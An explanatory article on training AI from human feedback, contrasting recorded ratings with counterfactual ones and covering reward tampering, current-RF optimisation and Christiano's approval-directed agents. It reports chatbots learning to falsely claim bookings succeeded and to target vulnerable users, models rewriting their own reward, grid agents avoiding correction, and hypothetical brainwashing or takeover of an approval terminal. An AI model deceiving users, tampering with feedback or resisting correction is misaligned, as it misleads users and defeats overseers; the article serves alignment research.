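# Optimising the feedback a person would have given instead of the feedback recorded

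## Recorded feedback and the feedback a person would have given

Developers train many AI systems on feedback from people. A person responds to what the system did with a thumbs-up, a score or a choice between two answers, and training adjusts the system to earn better feedback. Training uses the recorded feedback, meaning the rating that actually reaches the learning system, and many things besides good work can produce a high rating. Since 2014, when the researcher Paul Christiano described what he called approval-directed agents, a number of loosely related proposals have instead aimed for the system to choose what a person *would*, by some estimate, have rated highly, whatever rating is recorded. Their proponents hope that such a system gains nothing by interfering with the rating or with the person who gives it. How far that hope is justified depends on what "would have" means, and people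 have used it to mean quite different things.

### Four ways to a high rating

A developer might train a personal assistant, a program that books travel and gives advice, to raise the average satisfaction rating it gets from its user after each job. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses an assistant like this as its motivating example. The user is the evaluator, the person whose feedback counts. The assistant can raise its score by helping the user, but also by looking helpful when it isn't, making the user easier to please, or altering the stored rating.

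Looking helpful is the best documented of the false routes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by a second language model. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket through a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users marked the chatbot down for admitting the error, and it soon learned to tell them the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. In a therapy setting, training still produced harmful advice when only 2% of the users rewarded it. The chatbot identified those users from cues about their character and treated everyone else normally.

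All of these users were simulated, but Williams and colleagues gave them limits that real people share. People like to hear that they are right, they rate before the consequences arrive, and they cannot see what a chatbot did in the background. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same problem in a commercial product, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. Trials with a small number of users had looked good before launch, perhaps partly because they also counted thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

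There is less evidence of assistants making users easier to please. Uesato and colleagues worry that their assistant would shift the user toward giving high ratings, or toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, imagine a traffic system that nudges people toward destinations that are easier to reach. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring such an effect in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than unflattering ones. In live chats about a real quarrel of their own, those who talked to the flattering model also judged themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Flattery therefore changed users' judgement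 as well as earning better ratings, but the researchers had made the model flattering by design. They did not show a model learning to change people in order to get better ratings later.

Altering the stored number is mostly far-fetched for a booking assistant, but the behaviour is easy to produce in a laboratory. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world that stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push like any other object. A standard learning agent carried off the blocks and ignored the apples it was supposed to collect. For language models, the evidence review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were easier and easier to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote their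 own reward function, without having been trained to do so. This happened in under 1% of cases, and the review cautions that such a curriculum may not arise naturally. But opportunities to tamper are growing. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures reward gaming in AI agents, notes that agents can now act on the environments that evaluate them. It cites a 2026 study by Qi and colleagues in which agents trained on deliberately vulnerable environments attacked simulated third-party systems to obtain higher rewards.

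Looking helpful is *gaming*: the assistant scores well on the existing evaluation without doing what the user wanted. Making the user easier to please and altering the number are both *tampering*, because they change the process that produces the feedback, which includes the user's own views. Kumar and colleagues trace the difference to two assumptions that designers usually make without noticing. The first is that feedback is secure, meaning that nothing the agent does can make the feedback it receives differ from the true feedback. Tampering violates this assumption. The second is that feedback is accurate, meaning that it represents what the evaluator really prefers. Gaming happens when it doesn't. The two problems need different remedies, because locking the database does not prevent the false booking, and a better-informed user does not stop the assistant from altering an unlocked database.

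Researchers disagree about whether tampering is a kind of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as one kind of "specification gaming", their term for satisfying the literal wording of an objective without achieving its purpose. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) exclude gaming from tampering but include inappropriate influence on the information that the reward depends on. By that standard, an assistant that intercepts the airline's failure notice is tampering, but it is less clear whether one that only keeps quiet about the failure is. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures another borderline case, in which a capable agent may leave the evaluator alone and produce work that is increasingly hard to assess. The narrow sense of gaming, which excludes tampering, is more useful for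 comparing proposals because a proposal can stop tampering completely without reducing gaming.

### Reward and expected utility

An agent, in the technical sense, is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it picks in each situation. A reward is a number that the agent receives as it goes along. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy from that received signal: the agent acts, the reward arrives, and the method makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the goal as choosing the policy with the highest value of

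$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0, \pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $s_0$ is the starting situation. At each step $t$, up to the last step $T$, the agent is in situation $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and receives the reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. $\Sigma$ adds up the rewards from all the steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this total over all the ways events could unfold from $s_0$ under the policy, each weighted by its probability. For the assistant, $a_t$ might be a message or a call to the booking tool, and the reward is the satisfaction rating.

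The formula does not distinguish a rating that reflects good service from one that does not. Everitt and colleagues therefore separate the intended reward, which expresses what the evaluator wants done, from the observed reward, the number that arrives. In the simplest case that Uesato and colleagues analyse, the two differ by an added amount:

$$\text{observed feedback} = \delta(s, a) + c(s')$$

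where $\delta(s, a)$ is the evaluator's true approval of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $c(s')$ is whatever distortion comes with the situation $s'$ that the action leads to. A standard learner maximises the sum. If a perfect booking is worth 5 and an edit to the database adds 100, the best policy by the learner's lights is to edit the database, and the learning method has worked exactly as designed.

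Expected-utility maximisation is a theory of choice, and it need not involve any incoming signal. The agent has a model of the world, which supplies the probability of each outcome given each possible act, and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value. It picks the act with the highest probability-weighted value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula as

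$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

where $A$ is an act, $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

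As the survey notes, choosing a policy to maximise expected summed reward is an instance of maximising expected utility. For the assistant, the important difference is what the utility depends on. If it depends on the record showing a 5, an assistant that plans well will plan to alter the record. A false entry is worth nothing if the utility depends instead on whether the user would have been happy with the trip. *Learning What to Value* (2011) argued that agents built to maximise expected reward have a goal that does not match human goals. Researchers still dispute whether an agent with the other kind of goal, such as choosing a trip the user would have been happy with, is still a reinforcement learner.

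### What "inferred feedback" can mean

Inferred feedback is the system's estimate of what the evaluator would say, used in place of a recorded rating. The term covers at least three kinds of estimate, which differ in the protection they give.

The simplest approach is to predict the rating that will be recorded. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output, to predict the probability of a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. They then used the prediction as a reward in training, and in a live test the version that gave it the most weight received 28% more hearts.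 That version's tone also became bubblier, and the researchers warn that optimising harder produces replies that keep signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", which makes sense because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In a more recent training set-up, from *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a judge predicts the user's satisfaction score from the conversation and the user's stated wishes. One such user wants to drink and is looking for an excuse, and a reply that supplies the excuse can score well.

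A forecast can also be counterfactual, such as an estimate of the rating the user would give if the assistant had never tried to change their opinions and could not alter the record. Everitt and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent estimates what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy.

The remaining possibility is to estimate what the evaluator would say if they knew more. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who relies on inaccurate news and approves of an action they would disapprove of if they knew better.

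The assistant example shows how much recorded feedback can differ from the feedback a person would have given. Suppose a flight booking has failed and the assistant has four options. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the assistant does | Forecast of the rating on record | Rating from the user as they were this morning, seeing only the assistant's messages | Judgement of that same user, knowing everything the assistant did |
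|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the failure and finds a train | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Announces that the flight is booked | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Persuades the user that every effort deserves a 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Writes a 5 into the database and does nothing else | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues use a causal test for incentives: an agent has an incentive to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would raise its reward. Under the forecast, persuasion and the database edit both pass this test, and a more accurate forecast strengthens both incentives because it counts every cause of a high rating. A network trained only on old conversations might not predict the effect of the database edit, but it would learn that effect once developers retrained it on the altered records. Asking about this morning's user removes both incentives to tamper, since nothing the assistant does today can change who the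 user was this morning. The false booking claim would still be rated above the honest report, because that user would believe it too. The honest report is rated highest only when the estimate also supplies the missing facts.

These results depend on details that are easy to get wrong. If the assistant estimates the judgement of an informed user whose standards it has already lowered, it again has a reason to lower them. The estimate must also be based on evidence, and if that evidence is a stream of new ratings, the assistant again has an incentive to tamper with the ratings to change the estimate.

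We can ask three questions about any proposal of this kind: what does it treat as hypothetical, which route to a false score does that close, and what is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the evaluator wants? For this morning's user, the hypothetical part is a mind and a record that the assistant has not touched. This rules out both kinds of tampering, but the proxy is still an opinion formed from the assistant's messages alone. Adding the missing facts closes the gap that the false booking exploited. The score then relies on a model of how a person would react to facts they have never heard, and there may never be a real rating to check it against.

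## Judging plans by the current reward function

In 2022 several alignment researchers argued online about how useful it is to estimate what a person would say. John Wentworth held that human approval is a poor proxy for what people want, and that a system good enough at raising approval would find cases where people approve of things they don't want. Tom Everitt of DeepMind replied that designers can use AI systems to help people judge, for instance by having two systems debate in front of them. He said designers can also model how an agent's behaviour influences people, and then optimise the feedback those people would have given if the agent had not changed their preferences.

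Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to do the latter. The designer marks part of the situation, such as a user's opinions, as "delicate", which means the agent should not use it as a means to an end. Training then credits an action only for the share of its effect on expected reward that does not pass through the delicate part. If a message raises a rating from 3 to 5 only by lowering the user's standards, the agent gets no credit for the extra two points.

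Wentworth accepted that optimising hypothetical feedback is a valid way to stop an agent from changing human preferences. But he thought such an agent is no longer doing reinforcement learning, because it maximises expected utility under a fixed model instead of optimising a signal from the environment. He also thought hypothetical feedback was still a poor proxy, because a person whom the agent has never influenced can still misjudge what it does. Everitt was more hopeful. He suspected that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, where a mistake would not be catastrophic, and that they would reliably reject a plan that would kill them if they understood its main consequences. But Wentworth was worried about plans that people misunderstand, and it is difficult to ensure that people understand them, because developers have only human feedback with which to train the assistants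 that would explain such plans.

### Scoring the future with today's function

Wentworth's claims are easier to assess when the evaluator is a program. Everitt and colleagues analysed that case in their paper on reward tampering (2019, revised 2021). The program is an implemented reward function, which converts information about the situation into a numerical reward for the agent. Developers often train it on human feedback and may keep updating it while the agent is running. An agent can therefore raise its reward by rewriting the program or by interfering with the updates. In some versions of Super Mario, for instance, a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable game-playing agent could use it to set its own score. More speculatively, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could design its own update that always gives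 it the maximum reward.

A standard agent that makes a decision at time $k$ picks the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $m$ is the last step, and $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function's settings at step $t$. A plan that changes the settings to more generous ones raises the sum. The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation (RF is short for reward function), changes one subscript:

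$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent scores every later situation using $\Theta_k$, the reward function's settings at the time of the decision. It simulates where a plan would lead and works out what the current function would award at each step. Rewriting the function tomorrow would change the later settings, but the agent cannot change $\Theta_k$ because it is already in the past.

Everitt and colleagues test for incentives with causal diagrams, in which arrows represent influence. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from the agent's action to a reward it is maximising. For the standard agent, one such chain runs from the action through the next settings to the next reward. Scoring with $\Theta_k$ breaks that direct chain. The test can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow only means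 that influence is possible.

The second sum adds up hypothetical verdicts, not recorded feedback, on situations that have not occurred and may never occur. A program can supply as many of these verdicts as the agent needs because it will run on any input. Since a human evaluator can't supply that many, the method then needs a reward model or some other stand-in for the person.

Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem. In 2007 he was designing "Gödel machines", programs able to change any part of their own code, including the part that defines their reward. His solution was for the program to evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. Daniel Dewey proposed a closely related design in *Learning What to Value* (2011), which he called an observation-utility maximiser. This agent assesses a plan by predicting the history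 of observations and actions that would result and applying its utility function to that history, so a high number on the reward channel does not in itself add to the plan's utility.

### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The user wants diamonds. At each step the agent's reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

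Each of the two settings is either +1 or −1 and has its own square on the grid. The agent flips a setting by standing on its square. The user also has a square, and visiting it sets both settings to the values the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the settings are wrong and reward rocks. The designer hopes that the agent will visit the user's square, receive the correction and then leave the settings alone.

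The two sums rank the agent's options differently. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and the initial settings are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Once the objects are in the goal area, the scores per step are:

| Plan | Score under the settings in force by then | Score under the initial settings |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and push in the rock | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the diamond setting and push in both objects | 2 | 0 |
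| Visit the user and then push in the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Visit the user and then push in the rock | −1 | 1 |

A standard agent maximises the score under whatever settings are in force when the score is calculated, so it makes both settings positive and collects everything, as Everitt and colleagues find for their grid.

Under the initial settings, the agent gains nothing by flipping a setting. Whether it will visit the user is harder to predict, because current-RF optimisation has the agent plan again at every step with the reward function it has then. Once the user has corrected the settings, the agent will choose its next action by the corrected ones. It may therefore spend several steps bringing in rocks and then push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, and the agent's behaviour depends on whether it allows for it when planning.

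Suppose first that the agent considers how a visit to the user would change its later behaviour. It predicts that after the visit it will push in the diamond, which is worth −1 by its present settings. Avoiding the user and pushing in the rock is worth 1. It therefore walks around the user, stays off the settings squares and gathers rocks. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would tend to preserve their goals for this reason. Current-RF optimisation removes the incentive to inflate the reward, but this agent still has an incentive to stop the user from correcting its settings, which is also tampering.

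An agent can instead plan as if its present settings would govern all its later actions. It then predicts that it will still push the rock in after visiting the user, so it expects the visit not to reduce its reward. The agent starts directly above the user, with a wall on its right, and the natural route to the rocks passes through the user's square. The agent takes that route, the settings change, and from then on it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues adapted this approach from 2016 work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

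The good result depends partly on the layout, since the agent would have gathered rocks if the user had been standing out of the way. The agent does not resist correction, but it does not seek it either. It also bases its plans on a false prediction about its own behaviour, so it may start work that it will abandon after the next update. Agents that treat the intended reward as uncertain can prepare for several possible corrections, which may make them more careful about side effects.

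Everitt and colleagues argue that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The agent that anticipates that its objective will change is better only if the reward function is already right. Designers rarely get a reward function right the first time, so the agent that ignores the change looks like the safer default.

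### What the reward function must be like

These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function. One is that it is private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can inspect the reward function, the agent may have a reason to rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Privacy seems hard to guarantee for a commercial system, since customers, rivals and other AI systems may learn something about what it optimises.

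The function must also be state-based, meaning that its reward for a given step depends on the situation at that step and not on the settings at that time. A function that gave a bonus whenever the diamond setting was +1 would break this rule, and an agent scoring plans with it would have a reason to flip the setting to +1.

Finally, the settings must reveal nothing about how the world works. If the user's corrections hinted at where to find diamonds, an agent that anticipates its later behaviour might alter the settings just to see how the user responded. An agent that ignores later changes avoids this problem if it plans as though it will never observe the later settings, so it needs only the other two assumptions. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real situations will not fully satisfy all three assumptions, and suggest that designers judge case by case how far they hold.

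Even when they do hold, the method protects only the reward function, and a person's opinions may be part of what that function scores. If the booking assistant's reward model gives a high score to any conversation that ends with a delighted user, then persuading the user to be delighted scores well without anyone changing the model. The user as they were that morning, before the assistant could change their standards, would give a different answer, but current-RF optimisation does not include that earlier user unless a designer builds them into the function.

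### Corrupting what the function receives

Most reward functions take in information about the world only through observations, such as those from a camera, a log or a GPS receiver. An agent can corrupt these observations without changing the reward function, which Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

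In a second version of the grid, the agent can see only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Visiting a certain square adds a fake diamond to its view, which moves with the agent like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. Scoring plans with the current reward function does not prevent this, because that function also gives full reward to a view of four diamonds. An agent that plans with the same observations has some reason to keep them accurate, but it loses that reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

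In principle, a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history could solve the problem. It could give reward only while the agent followed one approved sequence of actions, which in this grid is up, right, then stop. But a designer who can write down the correct sequence could simply program the agent to follow it.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard suggested a more practical remedy, which scores the agent's estimate of the situation instead of its raw observations. An agent that plans ahead needs such an estimate to predict what it will observe next. In the grid, the agent sees the real diamonds before it adds any pictures, and it can clear its view later by adding a fifth picture, which removes all the pictures. Its estimate must therefore include where the real diamonds are if it is to predict future observations accurately. If the reward function is applied to that estimate, the pictures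 add nothing to the score.

In the booking assistant example, this would supply one of the facts the user lacked. The assistant received the booking tool's error message, so a good internal estimate would include the failed booking, and a reward function with access to that estimate would score the false announcement lower. However, if no observation ever reveals whether a task has succeeded, the estimate will not contain that information.

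The reward function must also interpret the estimate correctly, or the agent can score well by getting into internal states that the function misreads. In a simple example from Everitt and colleagues, one predictive model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models, an unchanged reward function would favour the opposite behaviour.

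An agent might therefore try to protect or alter the predictive model. If it anticipates the effect of a changed model, it may try to preserve the one it has, and so might resist further training. An agent that plans as if its present model will stay in use has no reason to preserve the model or resist training, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is private. For a large neural network, the harder problem may be finding the relevant beliefs at all. Everitt and colleagues left it to later experiments to test whether training can encourage agents to have beliefs that a reward function can read.

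### Is it still reinforcement learning?

Wentworth's description fits current-RF optimisation in one respect, because the agent compares predicted futures under a fixed function without needing a signal from the environment. Everitt and colleagues likewise describe the switch from $\Theta_t$ to $\Theta_k$ as a change of utility function. They still present current-RF optimisation as a design for reinforcement learners, because they apply that term to any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal.

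An agent that tampers and one that does not can both be described as expected-utility maximisers, so that label cannot explain why they differ. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that any behaviour can be rationalised as expected-utility maximisation. For any complete policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to every other history, and the agent maximises this function by following the policy.

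The choice of algorithm does not distinguish the two kinds of agent either. A developer can train a reward model on human ratings, freeze it, let an agent act in a simulator, and pass the model's scores to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The scores serve as the algorithm's rewards, but they are also the utilities that a fixed function assigns to simulated outcomes, so the system is both a reinforcement learner and an expected-utility maximiser.

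The two ways of planning for a correction may have counterparts among standard algorithms. SARSA learns the value of an action partly from the action the agent actually takes next, and Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of it naturally account for later changes in behaviour. Q-learning calculates that value as if the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it actually does, so it may naturally ignore such changes.

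It matters whether the agent's actions can affect how its score is produced. In the simulator they cannot, as long as the reward model runs somewhere the simulated actions do not reach. But if the agent learns in the real world and its reward comes from a computer it can access, it could write the reward itself. The developer may think of the reward function as fixed, but the learning algorithm responds to whatever number it receives.

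Later updates to the reward model can bring the problem back even when the computer is secure. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes the classic utility maximiser as a "wrapper mind", whose optimisation is wrapped around a core utility function that no feedback can change. An assistant whose developers retrain its reward model every few months does not fit that description. Between updates, it may score its plans with the current model and gain nothing by influencing the next one. But if training also credits its actions with the scores that later models assign, the objective is again the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, and the assistant can increase that sum by distorting the ratings used to train the next model. Wentworth's distinction therefore holds under any optimisation algorithm as long as the function stays fixed and the agent cannot alter it.

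### Whether reward becomes the goal

Much of this analysis treats a trained agent as if it pursued whatever its reward function rewards. Alex Turner, who also took part in the 2022 discussion, disputed that. He argued that reward changes an agent by strengthening or weakening the patterns of computation that led to an action, and that getting reward need not become the agent's goal. For example, if a developer penalises a model each time they catch it lying, the model might learn to be honest wherever a human would lie, or it might learn something quite alien. Turner therefore thought designers should work out which feedback signals will reliably produce the kind of thinking they want, rather than look for a signal that is safe to maximise. As evidence, he pointed to people, who learn by reinforcement and value positive feedback to some extent but do not generally devote their lives to maximising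 it.

Ramana Kumar, who had started the discussion and is one of Everitt's co-authors, argued the opposing case. He said that training selects for whatever earns high feedback. A system that understands where its feedback comes from, and pursues it, will earn a lot, so a sufficiently good training process should find such a system. Turner denied that this follows, even if the training process works well.

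The REALab agent that carried off its reward blocks shows that ordinary training can produce tampering. But tampering is far from automatic, since Denison and colleagues' language models rarely rewrote their reward function. Neither experiment makes clear whether the system had reward as its goal or had learned a habit that happened to increase its reward.

Turner's objection also limits the guarantees of current-RF optimisation. The results apply to an agent that actually chooses its actions to maximise the stated sum. A neural network that learns to score well on that sum may acquire another goal, which tampering might serve. Everitt and colleagues set this problem aside and analyse only the training objective. A system that explicitly carries out the planning calculation is less exposed to this problem than a network whose goals nobody has specified.

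Wentworth replied that his argument was mainly about whatever designers ultimately look at to see how well a system is doing and to notice problems, rather than about the reward signal. Designers revise the system based on what they see there, so the faults they don't see remain. If they use reward only to shape what goes on inside the system, his argument does not apply to reward.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that training on human feedback makes such faults harder to find. He compares it to a software executive whose pay scheme penalises error messages, so that some bugs get fixed but the rest become much less visible. Similarly, training on feedback may solve some problems while making it more likely that a later catastrophic error will arrive without warning. After talking with Wentworth, Turner agreed that designers cannot solve alignment just by checking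 whether a system does good things and adjusting its training until it seems aligned. They would need substantial theory to interpret what they saw. He still wanted a step-by-step account of how human approval would fail as a training signal.

The user on the grid corrects the settings every time the agent visits, but a real user has to notice a fault before correcting it. An agent that ignores future corrections will not try to prevent them, but the user has no reason to make one if the agent's rocks look like diamonds.

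## Approval-directed agents

Current-RF optimisation depends on a program that can judge any number of imagined futures. Paul Christiano's proposal replaces the program with an estimate of a person's judgement, and the person judges the agent's next action instead of the future. Christiano described it in 2014 in an essay, *Approval directed agents* on the website Arbital. Its evaluator is a human called Hugh, and the agent is called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

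$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{the rating Hugh would give } a\right]$$

Here $a^*$ is the chosen action, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say.

Christiano contrasts this with goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent chooses actions for the results it expects from them. A goal-directed chess program plays the moves most likely to win, whereas Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think best. Arthur won't make a winning sacrifice that would look like a blunder to Hugh even after long thought. Consequences still matter, because Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to turn out better. But Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of its decisions.

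Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, because Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each action, much as an experienced assistant can often tell what their manager would say without asking. One Hugh can therefore oversee many agents with little effort. The hypothetical Hugh can also spend far longer on each decision than the real one could, with powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can even judge very small steps, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. Christiano thought that an agent making billions of small decisions a second, each with that much thought behind it, could be much smarter than Hugh.

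### Three ways to define approval

To build Arthur, a developer has to specify what "Hugh's approval" means. Christiano's Arbital essay assumes that the developer already has a black box that solves the hard part of building a sophisticated AI. It considers three such boxes, each of which accepts a different kind of question.

The easiest system to work with can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The developer asks it to suppose that Hugh, the evaluator, understands the situation and has a few hours to score an action from 0 to 1, and then to predict his score. A program repeats the question for every available action and takes the one with the highest expected score. The developer could replace Hugh with a panel of experts by changing a few words of the question. Today's language models will answer a question like this, but they need to know a lot about Hugh to answer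 it well.

The opposite extreme is a box that assesses only mathematically exact statements, such as whether a given algorithm returns a given output. The developer would then have to define Hugh's approval as an algorithm. Christiano had sketched some such definitions and was hesitant about them, though he found it promising that he could make any progress in such an extreme case. He expected real systems to share some but not all of our concepts.

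The third box can only learn from labelled examples, which Christiano considered harder still. Arthur maintains a model that predicts Arthur's observations and the approval score of every action at every step, and always takes the action with the highest predicted score. Hugh can enter a score for any action at any step, even one Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates its model. If Arthur is clever enough, it eventually learns that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh will later enter. Christiano would not have used this version where the stakes were high. He later came to believe that developers could build approval-directed agents by training neural networks in nearly the usual way. That approach most resembles learning from examples.

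The first two boxes estimate what Hugh would say under stated conditions. The third predicts an entry in a record, and an agent that uses this prediction usually has a reason to tamper with the record.

### The bridge

Arthur's behaviour also depends on how Hugh rates actions. If Arthur knew exactly how Hugh would rate each action, Hugh could give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, and Arthur would do what Hugh wanted. When Arthur is unsure, the size of the ratings matters as well as their order.

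The example in the Arbital essay is a bridge that may collapse. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse if it drives across, and also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other. Crossing gets a 1 if the bridge is sound and a 0 if it isn't, and staying gets the reverse:

$$\text{crossing: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99 \qquad \text{staying: } 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

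Arthur drives across. These ratings favour whichever action is most likely to be the best one, however bad the alternative outcome would be.

Christiano suggests two remedies. Hugh can judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. He can also make his ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose he gives 1 for a safe crossing, −200 for a collapse and 0 for staying put. The expected rating for crossing is then

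$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-200) = -1.01$$

and Arthur stays where it is. Any penalty above 99 would have the same effect. The ratings don't have to be negative either. If Hugh converts them to a scale from 0 to 1, a collapse gets 0, a safe crossing gets 1 and staying gets about 0.995. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but that is no longer enough.

Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood which possibilities Arthur was considering. In high-stakes situations, Hugh should also sometimes give the top rating to stopping and asking the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly believes that it knows.

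### Making Hugh more generous

A commenter on the essay doubted that the version trained on examples was safe from tampering. They thought it resembled a short-sighted AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions to maximise future reward. They saw no reason why Arthur wouldn't take over the approval terminal if it could do so in a single step.

Christiano replied that an action can affect its own rating in two ways. It is the thing that Hugh rates, and it can also change how Hugh rates things. AIXI takes both effects into account, but Arthur considers only the first. Suppose action X makes Hugh add 0.2 to all his ratings, but he always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. With invented starting values, the ratings are:

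| Action | Hugh's rating if Arthur does not do X | Hugh's rating if Arthur does X |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximises the rating it will receive does X, because it would get 0.7 for doing X and 0.6 for doing Y. Arthur instead first estimates the probability $p$ that it will do X, then uses the same estimate to predict Hugh's rating of both actions. The expected ratings are $0.5 + 0.2p$ for X and $0.6 + 0.2p$ for Y, so Arthur chooses Y whatever the value of $p$.

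This only works if Hugh sometimes rates actions that Arthur did not take. If he rated only the actions Arthur took, the record would show 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, and a model trained on it would learn that X was better. Later experiments with approval also separate the action a person rates from the one the agent takes.

But manipulation could also change the order of Hugh's ratings. Suppose Hugh would give 0.8 to leaving him alone and 0 to brainwashing him, while a brainwashed Hugh would give 0 to leaving him alone and 1 to brainwashing him. An agent that maximises the rating it receives compares 0.8 with 1 and brainwashes him. Arthur's choice depends on $p$, now the probability that it will brainwash Hugh:

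$$\text{leave him alone: } 0.8\,(1-p) \qquad \text{brainwash him: } p$$

Brainwashing has the higher expected rating if $p$ is above about 0.44. Arthur therefore behaves well if it expects to, but if it expects to seize control, then seizing control has the higher expected rating and Arthur does it. The problem is worse because Hugh can enter ratings retroactively. Arthur might predict that a future version of itself will escape and enter high ratings for the actions that helped it escape, and so might take those actions now.

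Christiano accepted that the prophecy could be self-fulfilling, but said that Arthur has no intrinsic incentive to begin the takeover. He thought the main danger now came from outsiders, who might displace Hugh and then approve of whatever had helped them do it. The commenter had also pointed out that a single command could launch a network attack that disables the terminal and then takes as long as it needs to seize control. To prevent such attacks, Christiano suggested making each action too small to contain a whole plan for a takeover.

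His other suggestion was to define approval as what Hugh would say if the action had not happened. This is the stronger defence because an action that brainwashes Hugh can't change the approval it receives. However, this definition is harder to learn from examples, since Hugh enters every real score after Arthur has acted and might have influenced him.

### Putting the evaluator inside the loop

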